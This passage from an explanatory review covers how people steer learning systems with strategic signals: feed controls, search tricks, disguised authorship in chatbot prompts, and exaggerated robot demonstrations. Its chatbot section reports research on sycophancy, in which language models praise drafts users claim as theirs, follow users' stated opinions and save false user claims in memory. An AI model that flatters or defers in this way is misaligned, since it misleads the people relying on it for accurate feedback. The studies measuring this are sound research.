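The button helps because it lets viewers send a message separately from choosing what to listen to. The effort of pressing it does not help, since a button that takes less effort shortens the horizon further, and one that takes an effort of 4 would bring it back to five rounds. This suggests that platforms should make "Not interested" easy to find and should act on it even when the same person keeps watching.

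Whether the listener is distorting anything depends on which preference the platform is supposed to learn. Her refusals hide how long she would listen to the singer but help the platform learn what she wants while she works. The result is theoretical and assumes that users know how much they value each option and that the platform can work out how different kinds of users behave. Real listeners may not know how many songs they need to refuse.

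### Promoting content to other people

Some viewers work together to steer recommendations for the benefit of others. For example, TikTok users have organised to engage with books by marginalised authors because they thought the algorithm was not promoting these books. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* analyses when such coordination works.

Many platforms predict a person's taste from other people's ratings. They have too many users and items to learn every preference, so they approximate the ratings with the few strongest, broad patterns and drop the rest. A pattern's singular value measures its strength, meaning how much of the ratings table it accounts for. In the simplest case, where a group of people all give one item the same rating and rate nothing else, the singular value equals the rating times the square root of the number of people.

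Suppose 100 readers rate a popular book 5, and four other readers rate a niche book 5. These two rating patterns have strengths of 50 and 10. A platform that ignores patterns weaker than 15 will lose the niche book's pattern and recommend the popular book to everyone, including the four readers who don't want it.

Now suppose 25 of the popular book's readers also rate the niche book, although they have no interest in it. If they rate it 2, the weaker pattern reaches only about 13 and nothing changes. If they rate it 3, it reaches about 16, and the platform recommends the niche book to the four people who want it. The 25 helpers still get the popular book, because they rated it higher. If they had rated the niche book above the popular one, the platform would have recommended the niche book to them.

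Under the paper's conditions, nobody's recommendations get worse and some people's improve. But the campaign only helps readers who like the chosen book. People with other unusual tastes still get recommendations they don't want. The platform may benefit too, since it can sell advertising against the extra engagement, even if the participants think of their campaign as a protest. The improvement depends on 25 people falsely appearing to have a mild interest in a book they don't care about.

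The paper also simulates a campaign using data from Goodreads, a site where people list and review books. The researchers trained a small language model on the records of 85,238 users to recommend young-adult books published in 2015. They altered the records so that 80% of readers of popular books had added one of ten little-read books to their shelves and interacted with earlier books by the same authors.

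Before the campaign, when the alternatives included books by popular authors, the model recommended Edwidge Danticat's book to 7% of the test readers who had shelved it. Afterwards, it recommended the book to 93% of them. For K.A. Holt, the figure rose from 58% to 96%. The model's overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%. Interacting with seven of the target authors worked no better than interacting with one. The gains were large, but each author had only 10 to 26 test readers, and a real campaign is unlikely to recruit 80% of a site's mainstream readers.

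In the paper's survey, 20 people said they had engaged with something to influence what others saw, and 16 of them mentioned promoting sources they liked or morally supported. In response to another question, 20 said they had avoided content for the same reason, some of them to limit misinformation or other harmful material. People who oppose a creator could also coordinate. The paper suggests studying bots and mass negative reviews, which could use the same mechanism to make other people's recommendations worse.

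### Telling the feed in writing

Platforms have begun to let users describe what they want in words. In December 2025, Instagram introduced a control called Your Algorithm for Reels, its video feed. According to TechRadar's *Instagram just gave users algorithm control*, it lists topics Instagram has inferred from what a person watches, likes, shares and quickly swipes past. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) explains that users can type topics they want to see more or less of. The company extended the control to its Explore page in April 2026 and later to the main feed, in English. Search Engine Land reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the change addresses the lack of control users often feel.

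Such a control could remove several reasons for indirect steering. The birdwatcher could type "birdwatching" instead of watching bad videos to prove an interest, and the listener could ask for calm music instead of refusing songs. Users can also see part of the system's estimate and correct it, as the Nest owners did when they edited their schedules. This should help people who would otherwise rely on stereotypes about which videos go together.

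However, the platform first fills the list by inferring interests from behaviour. If watching a video can still add a topic, a person who enjoys an occasional celebrity scandal has to avoid such videos or remember to remove the topic after watching one. Users can also exaggerate typed requests. Someone who wants slightly less politics might ask for none, expecting the platform to comply only partly. If the platform learns to discount such requests, honest users will get a smaller change than they asked for, just as honest drivers would get too little charge from a car charger that scaled down every request.

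Users also need to see that the control works. Social Media Today suggested that the control could give people "at least the illusion" of influencing their feed. A platform that earns money from viewing time has a reason to give typed requests little weight when they conflict with what keeps someone watching. Users who notice this will probably go back to shaping their feed by swiping.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how many people type topics instead of sending indirect signals, because Instagram holds the logs. The users Li and colleagues interviewed mentioned strategic swiping about as often as an older control, the "Not interested" button, which suggests that people may do both. A button that rejects one post is much less expressive than a written request, so the comparison may understate what written controls can do.

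Instagram could test this by giving the control to randomly selected users and promising some of them that, for a month, only typed topics would affect their recommendations. If those users began to watch videos they had previously swiped past, that would suggest they had been hiding their interest. If only the users without the promise kept swiping past such videos, the remaining problem would be that the platform still learns from everything else they do, despite the written control.

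## Search queries and chatbot prompts with false or irrelevant context

Search engines usually interpret a query rather than just match its words. Google corrects spelling, adds synonyms and uses the searcher's location to guess what an ambiguous word means, so "football" can bring up different sports in Leeds and Dallas. It also chooses what kind of answer to show, such as a map, a row of products or, since 2024, an AI Overview (a summary that a language model writes above the links). *AI overviews have transformed Google search* (Thomson, Nagappa and Weinbrand, 2025) describes how the results for "How to inspect a used car?" changed from a list of links at the start of 2024 to a completely different-looking page by the end of the year.

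### Swearing at a search engine

Some Google users wanted search links without the AI summary. In January 2025, word spread that adding a swear word to the query made the summary disappear. The trick had been circulating on Tumblr, according to SlashGear's *The Weird, Yet Useful Trick That Seems To Turn Off Google AI*, and Android Authority's *Want to turn off AI Overviews?* (2025) reported that it worked quite well. Ars Technica tested it by asking Google how to turn off its AI results, with a different adjective in each query. Every swear word removed the summary, but milder words such as "lousy" never did, according to Government Technology. Gizmodo guessed that Google had been too cautious in steering its Gemini model away from crude language.

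These reports show that the trick worked for a while. None of them measured how many people used it, and nobody else seems to have either.

The swear word is strategic input, because the searcher doesn't want to read pages that contain it. It isn't a false statement, but the engine may still treat it as part of the topic. Ars Technica warned that the word could change the list of links, which is the part of the page the searcher wanted. A naive learner trained on the query log might also infer that the searcher was angry or liked crude writing.

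SlashGear also mentions adding "reddit" to a search, which is closer to an honest request because many of these searchers do want to read Reddit discussions. Others may want any page by someone with experience of the subject, and add "reddit" because there is no simple way to ask for that. A search engine that took the word literally would overestimate this second group's interest in Reddit.

### Controls that need no stray words

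Search Engine World's *Turn off Google AI Mode Off?*, a guide that was online by May 2026, says that swearing in a query no longer stops Google's AI summaries and that adding "-ai" has become unreliable, though other guides from 2026 contradict the claim about "-ai". Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says that users cannot turn the summaries off but can choose a "Web" filter that shows only links. Adding "&udm=14" to the address of a results page has the same effect as the filter.

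| What the searcher does | What it is for | Does it remove the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a swear word | Nothing, officially | No longer |
| Adds "-ai" | Excluding pages that contain "ai" | Unreliably |
| Puts a phrase in quotation marks | Finding that exact phrase | Not designed to |
| Chooses verbatim mode | Searching without synonyms or spelling corrections | Not designed to |
| Chooses the Web filter or adds "&udm=14" | Showing only links | Yes |

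Quotation marks and verbatim mode help searchers whose words Google has misread. For example, they can stop Google from replacing an unusual surname with a common one. The Web filter gives people who swore in their queries what they wanted. Like the boost button in the British heating trial, it lets people ask for an exception directly, though Google may still learn from the choice.

The filter is easy to miss, which may be why people preferred to type a swear word into their search. Make Tech Easier reports that the filter is sometimes hidden under a "More" menu, and that a switch for the summaries in Google's experimental Labs settings does not work for everyone. People who still swear in their searches out of habit now get the summary anyway, and perhaps worse links.

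### How a stated author changes feedback

Chatbots tend to give the answer the user seems to want, even when it is less accurate, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Users who notice this have a reason to hide or lie about what they hope to hear when they ask a chatbot for its opinion of a draft.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They then asked again about the same texts with one sentence added, such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". They used GPT-4 to judge whether the new comments were more positive than the original ones. The comments usually became more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

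Those models are long out of date, but Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found the same pattern in GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows how often each sentence made the feedback more positive, excluding ties. 50% would mean the sentence had no consistent effect. The last column shows results for the same model when it was instructed to put accuracy before agreement.

| Added sentence | Ordinary assistant | Accuracy-first assistant |
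|---|---|---|
| "I really like" it | 95% | 65% |
| "I wrote" it | 80% | 64% |
| "I did not write" it | 46% | 48% |
| "I really dislike" it | 2% | 7% |

Disowning the text had little effect compared with not mentioning an author. So a writer who wants to avoid the flattery that comes with "I wrote this" can probably get most of the benefit by leaving those words out, without pretending a stranger wrote it. The instruction to put accuracy first also reduced the bias but did not remove it.

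The percentages measure how often the tone changed, not by how much, and they do not show which feedback was right. The feedback on a text with no stated author could also be too kind.

Labels also affect language models that grade text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models scored material 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when it was labelled as their own than when the same material was labelled as another's. One test in the public benchmark *Syco-bench* is closer to the disowned draft. It compares how models treat an idea when it is attributed to the user and when it is attributed to someone else. Models' results on the benchmark's four tests are only weakly related, so an assistant that is unaffected by authorship may still side with the user in an argument.

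### How much a stated opinion matters

Current models differ widely in how far they follow a user's opinion. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested 18 models on 349 claims, using prompts that ranged from sceptical to convinced. Other language models estimated how strongly each prompt and each answer supported the claim, as a probability. The researchers then fitted this equation for each claim:

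logit(answer) = α + β × logit(prompt)

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and α reflects the model's answer to an evenly balanced prompt. The score is the average β multiplied by 100, so a score of zero means the user's opinion makes no difference.

Suppose a model gives a claim a 50% chance when the prompt is balanced, so α is zero. A user who sounds 90% sure of the claim has a logit of about 2.2. With a score of 28, the model's logit becomes 0.28 × 2.2, or about 0.62, and its answer conveys a 65% chance. If the user sounded 90% sure that the claim was false, the answer would convey a 35% chance.

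Among the leading models of August 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had the highest conversational score, at 28, and Claude Fable 5 had the lowest, at about zero. When users assigned a task instead of discussing the claim, scores rose to between 17 and 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. Someone who asks Fable 5 whether a business plan is sound may therefore have no reason to hide their hopes, but they might get less resistance if they ask it to write a pitch.

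Some remedies only require honest rewording. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models were less sycophantic when users asked a question than when they made a statement, and more sycophantic when users wrote in the first person. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 models with downloadable weights on about 42,000 factual questions. Many prompts suggested an answer, which was sometimes wrong. Accuracy fell from 57% to 28% when a prompt introduced a wrong answer with "we think" and then asked "what do we think the answer is?" An opinion that the user was "not very sure" of had the least influence.

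Inventing high stakes had much less effect. Seo and colleagues compared prompts saying that the answer was for "a very important project" with prompts saying that the user was just curious, and accuracy differed by at most four percentage points. It differed by at most two points between prompts asking the model not to let the user down and prompts telling it that accuracy was optional. The questions were short and factual, so invented stakes might still produce longer or more careful comments on a draft.

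Attributing an opinion to somebody else can make an assistant more or less likely to agree with it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave false claims to four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. The models followed a claim most often when it came from an apparently credible source, less often when it came from the user, and less often still when it came from a neutral third party. Passing off a doubtful idea as a stranger's should therefore get the user a more independent answer, but passing it off as an expert's should get a less independent one.

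Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference, which suggests that the models' errors came more from giving the user's claim too much weight as evidence than from tailoring answers to please the reader. It also suggests that users gain little on factual questions by pretending they will never see the answer.

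When Shapira and colleagues instructed models not to defer to users, the models also became less willing to accept claims from reliable sources. Giving way to a user can also improve an answer. In *SycEval*, a 2025 test of three chatbots that newer models have since replaced, the chatbots gave way in 58% of cases. Giving way led to the right answer in 44% of all cases and the wrong one in 15%.

### What users say they do

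The best evidence on how people cope with sycophantic chatbots comes from a Reddit community about ChatGPT. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written there in the second half of 2025. Users described telling ChatGPT to challenge them, giving it a critical persona, comparing its answers with other chatbots' and skipping over the compliments. Some had pretended to be another person to test whether it was flattering them.

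One user advised against telling ChatGPT that you felt unwell after eating a banana and then asking whether bananas are an allergen. The user preferred to ask about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, so that ChatGPT could not infer the hoped-for answer. That question is more neutral, but it omits the symptom, which is the most useful evidence if the person really is allergic. In that case, a balanced account of bananas may be worse than a biased answer about allergies.

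Noshin and colleagues used keywords to estimate that about 8% of the discussions concerned custom prompts or instructions. They give no estimate for disguised authorship. They found the posts by searching for terms related to sycophancy, so the sample leaves out people who have never noticed it, and there may be many of them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people used a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. Only seven could describe a difference related to sycophancy, and 12 noticed no difference.

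Noshin and colleagues report that OpenAI recommends setting custom instructions and choosing a personality, while Anthropic's suggestions include using neutral wording, starting fresh conversations and checking other sources. The companies' published advice does not involve lying, but users advise one another to say that a stranger or a rival wrote their draft. Nobody appears to have measured how many people do this, or how many invent stakes.

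### One essay as "mine" and as "a rival's"

Suppose an applicant writes a scholarship essay about growing up above a bakery. A fair examiner would give it six out of ten and find four real faults. The applicant submits the essay to a chatbot in three separate conversations, changing only what they say about the author. The results below are invented.

| | "I wrote this" | No author mentioned | "A rival wrote this" |
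|---|---|---|---|
| Mark out of ten | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Real faults identified, out of four | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sound passages criticised | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The first version is too kind. The third, which came from calling the essay a rival's, identifies every real fault, but four of its eight complaints are wrong, and its mark is as far from the fair one as the first version's. It finds one more real fault than the version that leaves the author out, but adds three false ones. An experienced writer could ignore the bad advice and might find the harsh version useful. An applicant who followed all of it would spoil four good passages, and people often ask for feedback because they can't tell which passages are good.

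No study seems to have tested the word "rival", but the results from Naveed and Fain suggest two possibilities. If a chatbot treats a rival's essay like any other text the user didn't write, the lie will have little effect. If it infers that the user dislikes the rival and wants harsh criticism of the essay, the feedback will probably be much harsher. That would still be sycophancy, because the chatbot would be giving the criticism it inferred the user wanted.

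Submitting the essay under several descriptions can show how much the feedback depends on them. A fault the chatbot reports every time is less likely to be a product of the wording. The marks are harder to use, because averaging the highest and lowest gives exactly the right mark only when their errors cancel out, as the invented errors in this example do. To find out whether any wording makes feedback more accurate, researchers could put known faults into essays and count the real and false faults the chatbot reports under each description.

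An accuracy-first instruction lets the applicant ask for tougher feedback without lying, but tougher feedback may not improve the writing. Naveed and Fain had 198 people draft two complaint emails and revise them using a chatbot's comments. Those with the accuracy-first assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with nine for the ordinary one, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference. In a separate study of 200 people discussing policy, participants rated the accuracy-first assistant as less respectful and less satisfying, so some people who ask for bluntness may not like the result.

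### What a chatbot's memory may keep

A false description can outlast the conversation if the chatbot has a memory feature, which saves facts about the user for later. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without being asked. The researchers judged 84% of the memories to be directly grounded in what the user had said, but such a memory would still be false if the user's statement was.

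After the applicant's experiment, ChatGPT might save "The user is competing with a rival for a scholarship" and "The user's rival grew up above a bakery". The rival is imaginary, and the childhood is the applicant's own. If the applicant later asked for help with another personal statement, ChatGPT might advise them to avoid the bakery because a rival was already writing about it. Invented stakes could also be saved as false memories, such as that the user is about to lose their job.

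It is hard to predict whether a given lie will end up in memory. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes efforts to give ChatGPT accounts invented political views. The first attempt produced no memories. With a new approach, ChatGPT saved one persona's views on abortion only after eight prompts, but it then saved a statement of support for diversity programmes after one.

Notes about a user's mistaken belief can affect an assistant's later answers more than the original conversation would. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a related question. They gave the model either the whole earlier conversation or notes from one of three commercial memory systems. On moral questions that GPT-5.2 could otherwise answer correctly, it switched to the answer matching the user's mistake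 6% of the time with the full conversation and 41% of the time with notes from Mem0. On science questions, the figures were about 1% and 4%. The notes tended to keep the user's claim and drop the context that corrected it.

When the simulated user accepted the assistant's correction, the rate on moral questions with Mem0 fell from 42% to 7%. The user's mistakes were about science and morality, not authorship, but the result suggests the applicant should end the conversation by admitting they wrote the essay themselves.

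*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) found that explicitly asking ChatGPT to forget information did not remove it. Deleting individual prompts could also fail, because the chatbot's later replies still contained clues to what the user had written.

It is safer to start in a mode that keeps the conversation out of memory, called a temporary chat in ChatGPT and Gemini and an incognito chat in Claude. As Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *What should AI forget?*, users have to choose this mode when they begin a conversation, so it cannot help someone who has second thoughts halfway through. The researchers collected 179 cases in which people wanted an AI to forget something they had shared, but recruited only people who had had this experience, so the number does not show how common it is.

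Xu and colleagues also built a filter called Fence, which lets users choose kinds of sensitive information and keeps any conversation containing them out of memory. The 15 people who tried it found it easier to use and more trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. Fence would probably not filter out the applicant's lie, because a remark about who wrote an essay does not look sensitive.

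## Exaggerated demonstrations to robots that learn goals

Someone steering a robot arm towards a soup can may do best to point the joystick well to one side of it. If a notepad stands just to the right of the can, pointing straight at the can leaves the robot unsure which object the person wants. Pointing further left than they want the arm to go makes it clear that they want the can. In *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022) use the term "exaggeration" for an action that indicates the goal unambiguously in this way.

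Suppose the can is 10 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the notepad is 10 degrees to the right, and the robot initially treats them as equally likely goals. It uses the Boltzmann formula with β set to 10, and scores each input by the cosine of the angle between the joystick's direction and the direction to the object.

| Joystick direction | Estimated chance that the goal is the can | Speed towards the can |
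|---|---|---|
| 10° left, straight at the can | 65% | 100% |
| 40° left | 90% | 87% |
| 90° left | 97% | 17% |

Moderate exaggeration slows the arm's progress only slightly and removes most of the doubt about which goal the person intends. Pushing the arm straight sideways makes the goal even clearer but barely moves the arm closer to it.

### A game in which only the person knows the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person being watched is simply doing the task as well as possible. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) replaced this assumption with a two-player game between a human and a robot. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and they receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, and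 the robot starts with a probability for each possible value. The best solution is the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. The human gets no separate reward for teaching, but she shares the reward from the robot's later actions, so she has a reason to help it learn.

In their main example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes she cares only about her own two items.

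| | She makes two staples | She makes one of each |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from her items | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Robot's average estimate of θ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| What the robot makes | 90 staples | 50 of each |
| Reward from the robot's items | 45.90 | 50.00 |
| Total | 46.92 | 51.00 |

The estimate is 0.25 because a person who ignored the robot would make two staples whenever θ was below 0.5. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.10 later. This choice is best for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone who ignored the robot would make it only if θ were exactly 0.5.

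Her demonstration is false if taken literally, because the robot concludes that she likes both items equally. This does no harm while the robot can make 50 of each. But if it later had to use a machine that made only one kind of item, it would have no basis for choosing. If she had made two staples instead, the robot would have learned that she prefers staples.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning which parts of a map were valuable. An ordinary expert went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. An instructive demonstrator visited other valuable areas as well. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better after the instructive demonstrations. It did best when it assumed a moderate value of the rationality parameter. If the value was too low, the robot treated behaviour as random and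 learned nothing. If it was too high, the robot predicted the same perfect path for many different preferences.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved larger versions of the game. In their solutions, the human taught, the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and she got more of what she wanted. All of these results describe ideal players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users of such robots would behave similarly, but they did not test any users.

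### Showing a task and doing it

One route to a goal can be clearer than another that is equally short. Suppose a person starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid three squares wide and two high. They want a mug in the top left corner, and a plate is in the top right corner. They can go up and then left, or left and then up.

Suppose someone who is just fetching the mug starts by going left 45% of the time, up 45% and right, by mistake, 10%. Someone fetching the plate does the reverse. A person next to the mug then takes it 90% of the time if they want it and 10% if they want the plate. An observer who starts with no idea which object the person wants would reach these estimates for the mug:

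| Route | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Up, then left | 50% | 90% |
| Left, then up | 82% | 98% |

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) models a teacher who chooses each route with a probability proportional to the probability the observer ends up assigning to the true goal, raised to a power α. If α is zero, the teacher chooses at random, and as α grows, the teacher increasingly favours the clearest route. With α at 10, the teacher in this example goes left first about 69% of the time, whereas someone just fetching the mug has no preference between the two routes.

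Ho and colleagues tested the model on 60 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who moved around a grid with three possible goals. They told one group where the reward was and paid them for reaching it. They asked the other group to show a partner where it was and paid them according to how well the partner did. Two of the goals had a clearer route and a more ambiguous one, and each came up three times. The group showing a partner took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the other group. They also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

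In the second experiment, another 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Each of the three colours was either safe or dangerous, and stepping on a dangerous tile lost the player two points. Everyone first learned the rules by playing. One group then crossed the grid for points. The other group did the same, but also earned whatever points a partner won on a different grid after watching them cross.

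People who were just crossing the tiles took efficient routes. People who were showing which colours were safe visited a wider range of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles even when they could have used white ones, which were always safe. They also walked back and forth over safe tiles, making an average of 1.38 returns to squares they had already visited, compared with 0.10 for the other group. When Ho and colleagues gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, it learned the true values of the tiles better from the people who were showing. The exaggeration helped even though the algorithm treated everyone as just doing the task.

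Participants lost no points by walking back and forth over safe tiles, and the two groups earned about the same from their own crossings. The experiment therefore shows that people will spend a little extra time to be clear, but not what else they would give up. The participants also believed they were teaching a person, and might have behaved differently towards a robot, especially if they had a theory about how it learned.

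### Should a robot assume that people are teaching it?

If people are teaching, a robot could learn faster by expecting this. Milli and Dragan compare a pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, with a literal robot, which assumes the person is just doing the task.

In the grass example, suppose there is an even chance that grass is allowed and that, if it is, someone just walking to the goal uses it half the time. A literal robot that sees a person on the pavement estimates a one in three chance that grass is allowed. A pedagogic robot estimates zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed.

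Now suppose the robot can ask a question at a cost of 1, and that acting on the wrong belief costs 6. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot asks, since avoiding the grass without asking would cost 2 on average. The pedagogic robot sees no need to ask. These are their average costs, including the times when the person walks on the grass:

| | Person is teaching | Person is just walking |
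|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 0 | 1.50 |
| Literal robot | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Each robot makes a wrong assumption about one type of person. When the literal robot is paired with a teacher, it asks some unnecessary questions and loses 0.50. When the pedagogic robot is paired with an ordinary walker, it confidently avoids grass it could have used and loses 1.50.

Milli and Dragan prove that if the person and the robot want the same thing, the second mistake is at least as bad as the first on any task. The literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary walker, because the teacher has adapted to it. With an ordinary walker, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic robot, because it is the best possible robot for that person. A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with an ordinary walker.

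The proof does not show that the literal robot is better for every population. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than 60% of people are teaching. A designer therefore needs to know how many people teach, and how consistently they do so.

Milli and Dragan looked for an answer in the coloured-tile data from Ho and colleagues. As expected, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, though that difference could be due to chance. The pedagogic robot was more accurate with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem was how real people taught.

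People did not all teach in the same way, which partly explains the result. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop was too small to account for the result with real people, who must have departed from the model in other ways too.

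The pedagogic robot guessed people's goals no better when it was given a mixed model that predicted their movements much more accurately. Milli and Dragan use a small constructed example to show that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse at inferring the reason for it. In it, one goal is twice as common as the other, but the robot assumes that they are equally common. An inaccurate model of behaviour happens to offset that error, so it gives better guesses than the accurate model. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might do better to build simple robots that people find easy to teach than robots that try to account for the fact that people are teaching them.

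### Do people exaggerate when they share control of an arm?

In shared control, a person steers a robot while the robot estimates the person's goal and helps to reach it. If the estimate is wrong, the robot pulls towards the wrong object, so users have an immediate reason to make their goal clear. *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) found that tasks took about 30 seconds longer when the robot had the wrong goal or plan.

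They then tested whether people could learn to be clearer. Four novices moved their own arms to steer the arm of a robot called HERB towards one of two objects. During training, a display showed them which object the robot predicted and how confident it was, and they learned to swing out to the left or right instead of heading straight for the target. The researchers scored each movement from −1, for a confident wrong prediction, to 1, for a confident right one. The average score rose from 0.19 before training to 0.27 afterwards. For four other people, who used a simulated robot whose arm moved like a human one, it rose from 0.21 to 0.42.

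So people can exaggerate on request, but an awkward robot limits how well they do it. *Legible User Input for Intent Prediction*, by Lee, Dragan and Srinivasa, seems to describe the same eight people and adds some detail. One participant memorised which movement suited which layout and did badly on the test. Another thought a correct prediction was good enough and saw no reason to make the robot more confident. The robot gave no help during the tests, so participants gained nothing from making it more confident.

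Jonnavittula and Losey had the robot demonstrate the exaggeration. As a person steered towards the soup can or the notepad, the arm helped but veered to the side, in the direction that would have made the person's goal clearest. Each of the 27 participants used either this robot, an ordinary one that helped without veering, or one that came with written advice. People whose robot veered were the most likely to reach the right object with fewer joystick inputs than average. The difference from the ordinary robot was statistically significant for all three arrangements of the objects, and the difference from written advice was significant for two. Counting inputs is an indirect measure of exaggeration, but the result suggests that most people copied what the arm did.

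The habit of exaggerating did not carry over to a new setup in which the robot simply followed the joystick. The robot's confidence in the right goal was only 2% to 4% higher there than before the training. Jonnavittula and Losey suggest that people saw no need to exaggerate when the robot was not helping. This would be expected if people were exaggerating strategically, though they may also just have failed to generalise.

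One of the nine people whose robot veered never adapted. Confused by the arm's movements, this person pushed the opposite way to cancel them and go straight to the goal. If the arm veered left to make the can clearer, the correction would have pointed right, towards the notepad. The robot could then have taken it as evidence that the person wanted the notepad.

People also overdo their input because they cannot tell whether the robot has understood. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes users who keep steering a robot that has already identified their goal, because nothing shows them that it has. This resembles the British thermostat user who kept pressing the button after the model had begun to move. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024), people needed fewer inputs to guide a robot to their goal when the robot displayed its estimate of that goal. A display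 during training taught HERB's users to exaggerate, but one shown during a task can let people stop once the estimate is right.

A person's input also changes meaning as they get used to the robot. The same push may be a plain attempt on the first day and a deliberate signal on the third. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated a related problem, in which the demonstrator was still learning the task. The robot started with 25 equally likely sets of preferences, so the right one had a 4% chance. That figure had barely risen after 181 demonstrations when the robot wrongly assumed that the demonstrator already knew the task. The robot usually still did reasonably well if it allowed for learning but had some of the details wrong.

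### Robots that copy movements

Many recent robots learn to reproduce a movement from examples without estimating a goal, and they need to be taught quite differently. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) first used scripted demonstrations in a simulator, all of which completed the task. When the path, grip angle or timing varied between demonstrations, the robot's success rate fell by 70 percentage points on average.

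They then trained novices to be consistent. Twenty people wore headsets and moved real objects by hand, while the system converted their movements into demonstrations for a robot arm. Ten of them practised with a virtual corridor to stay inside, a guide to the right grip and a speed bar. The other ten practised just as much without these aids. Everyone then gave 30 demonstrations with no guidance, and the researchers trained a separate robot program on each person's set.

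The programs that learned from the trained group succeeded more often, by 63 percentage points on handling blocks and 55 on a longer task. Two months later, with no refresher, the same people still had an advantage of 24 points on reaching around an obstacle and 39 on picking up fruit. Being able to do the task was not enough to teach it well, since every demonstration in the study had succeeded, and practice without guidance did not close the gap.

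None of these people had to exaggerate, and they might well have done worse if they had. A robot that infers goals can use a wide swing to the left to work out which object the person wants, but a robot that copies movements may learn to swing left. The demonstrations also become less consistent if the teacher swings wide only on some attempts.

Researchers now sometimes ask for demonstrations with a deliberate emphasis. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), a study with 26 participants, included a task in which they gave the ten successful demonstrations they thought would help the robot most. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) asked participants to focus on "just what the robot doesn't understand" as they guided an arm that was learning to carry a mug of coffee while keeping it upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. A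 person who thought the problem was the laptop might steer far around it and pay less attention to keeping the mug close to the table. If the robot's program wrongly assumed that this person was just doing the task, it would give too little weight to staying close to the table.

### Where exaggeration stops helping

The risk of a naive learner taking an exaggeration at face value depends partly on what it is trying to learn. If the robot is deciding whether the goal is a can on the left or a notepad, a push too far to the left can only make it more confident that the goal is the can. But exaggeration can push the robot's estimate past the right answer when it is learning a quantity.

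Suppose a person wants the robot to keep coffee 20 cm from a laptop but steers it 60 cm around the laptop to make the point. If the robot only has to decide whether laptops matter, it will still decide correctly. If it learns the distance, it will keep 60 cm away and may be unable to get past the laptop on a narrow desk. Thermostats and car chargers also learn quantities, namely temperatures and charge targets, which is one reason exaggeration does more damage to their records.

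Dividing every demonstrated distance by three would be wrong for anyone who steered exactly 20 cm around the laptop, just as scaling down every charging request would be wrong for honest drivers. Giving everyone the same instructions may not solve this, because people who were asked to teach in the coloured-tile experiment taught in different ways.

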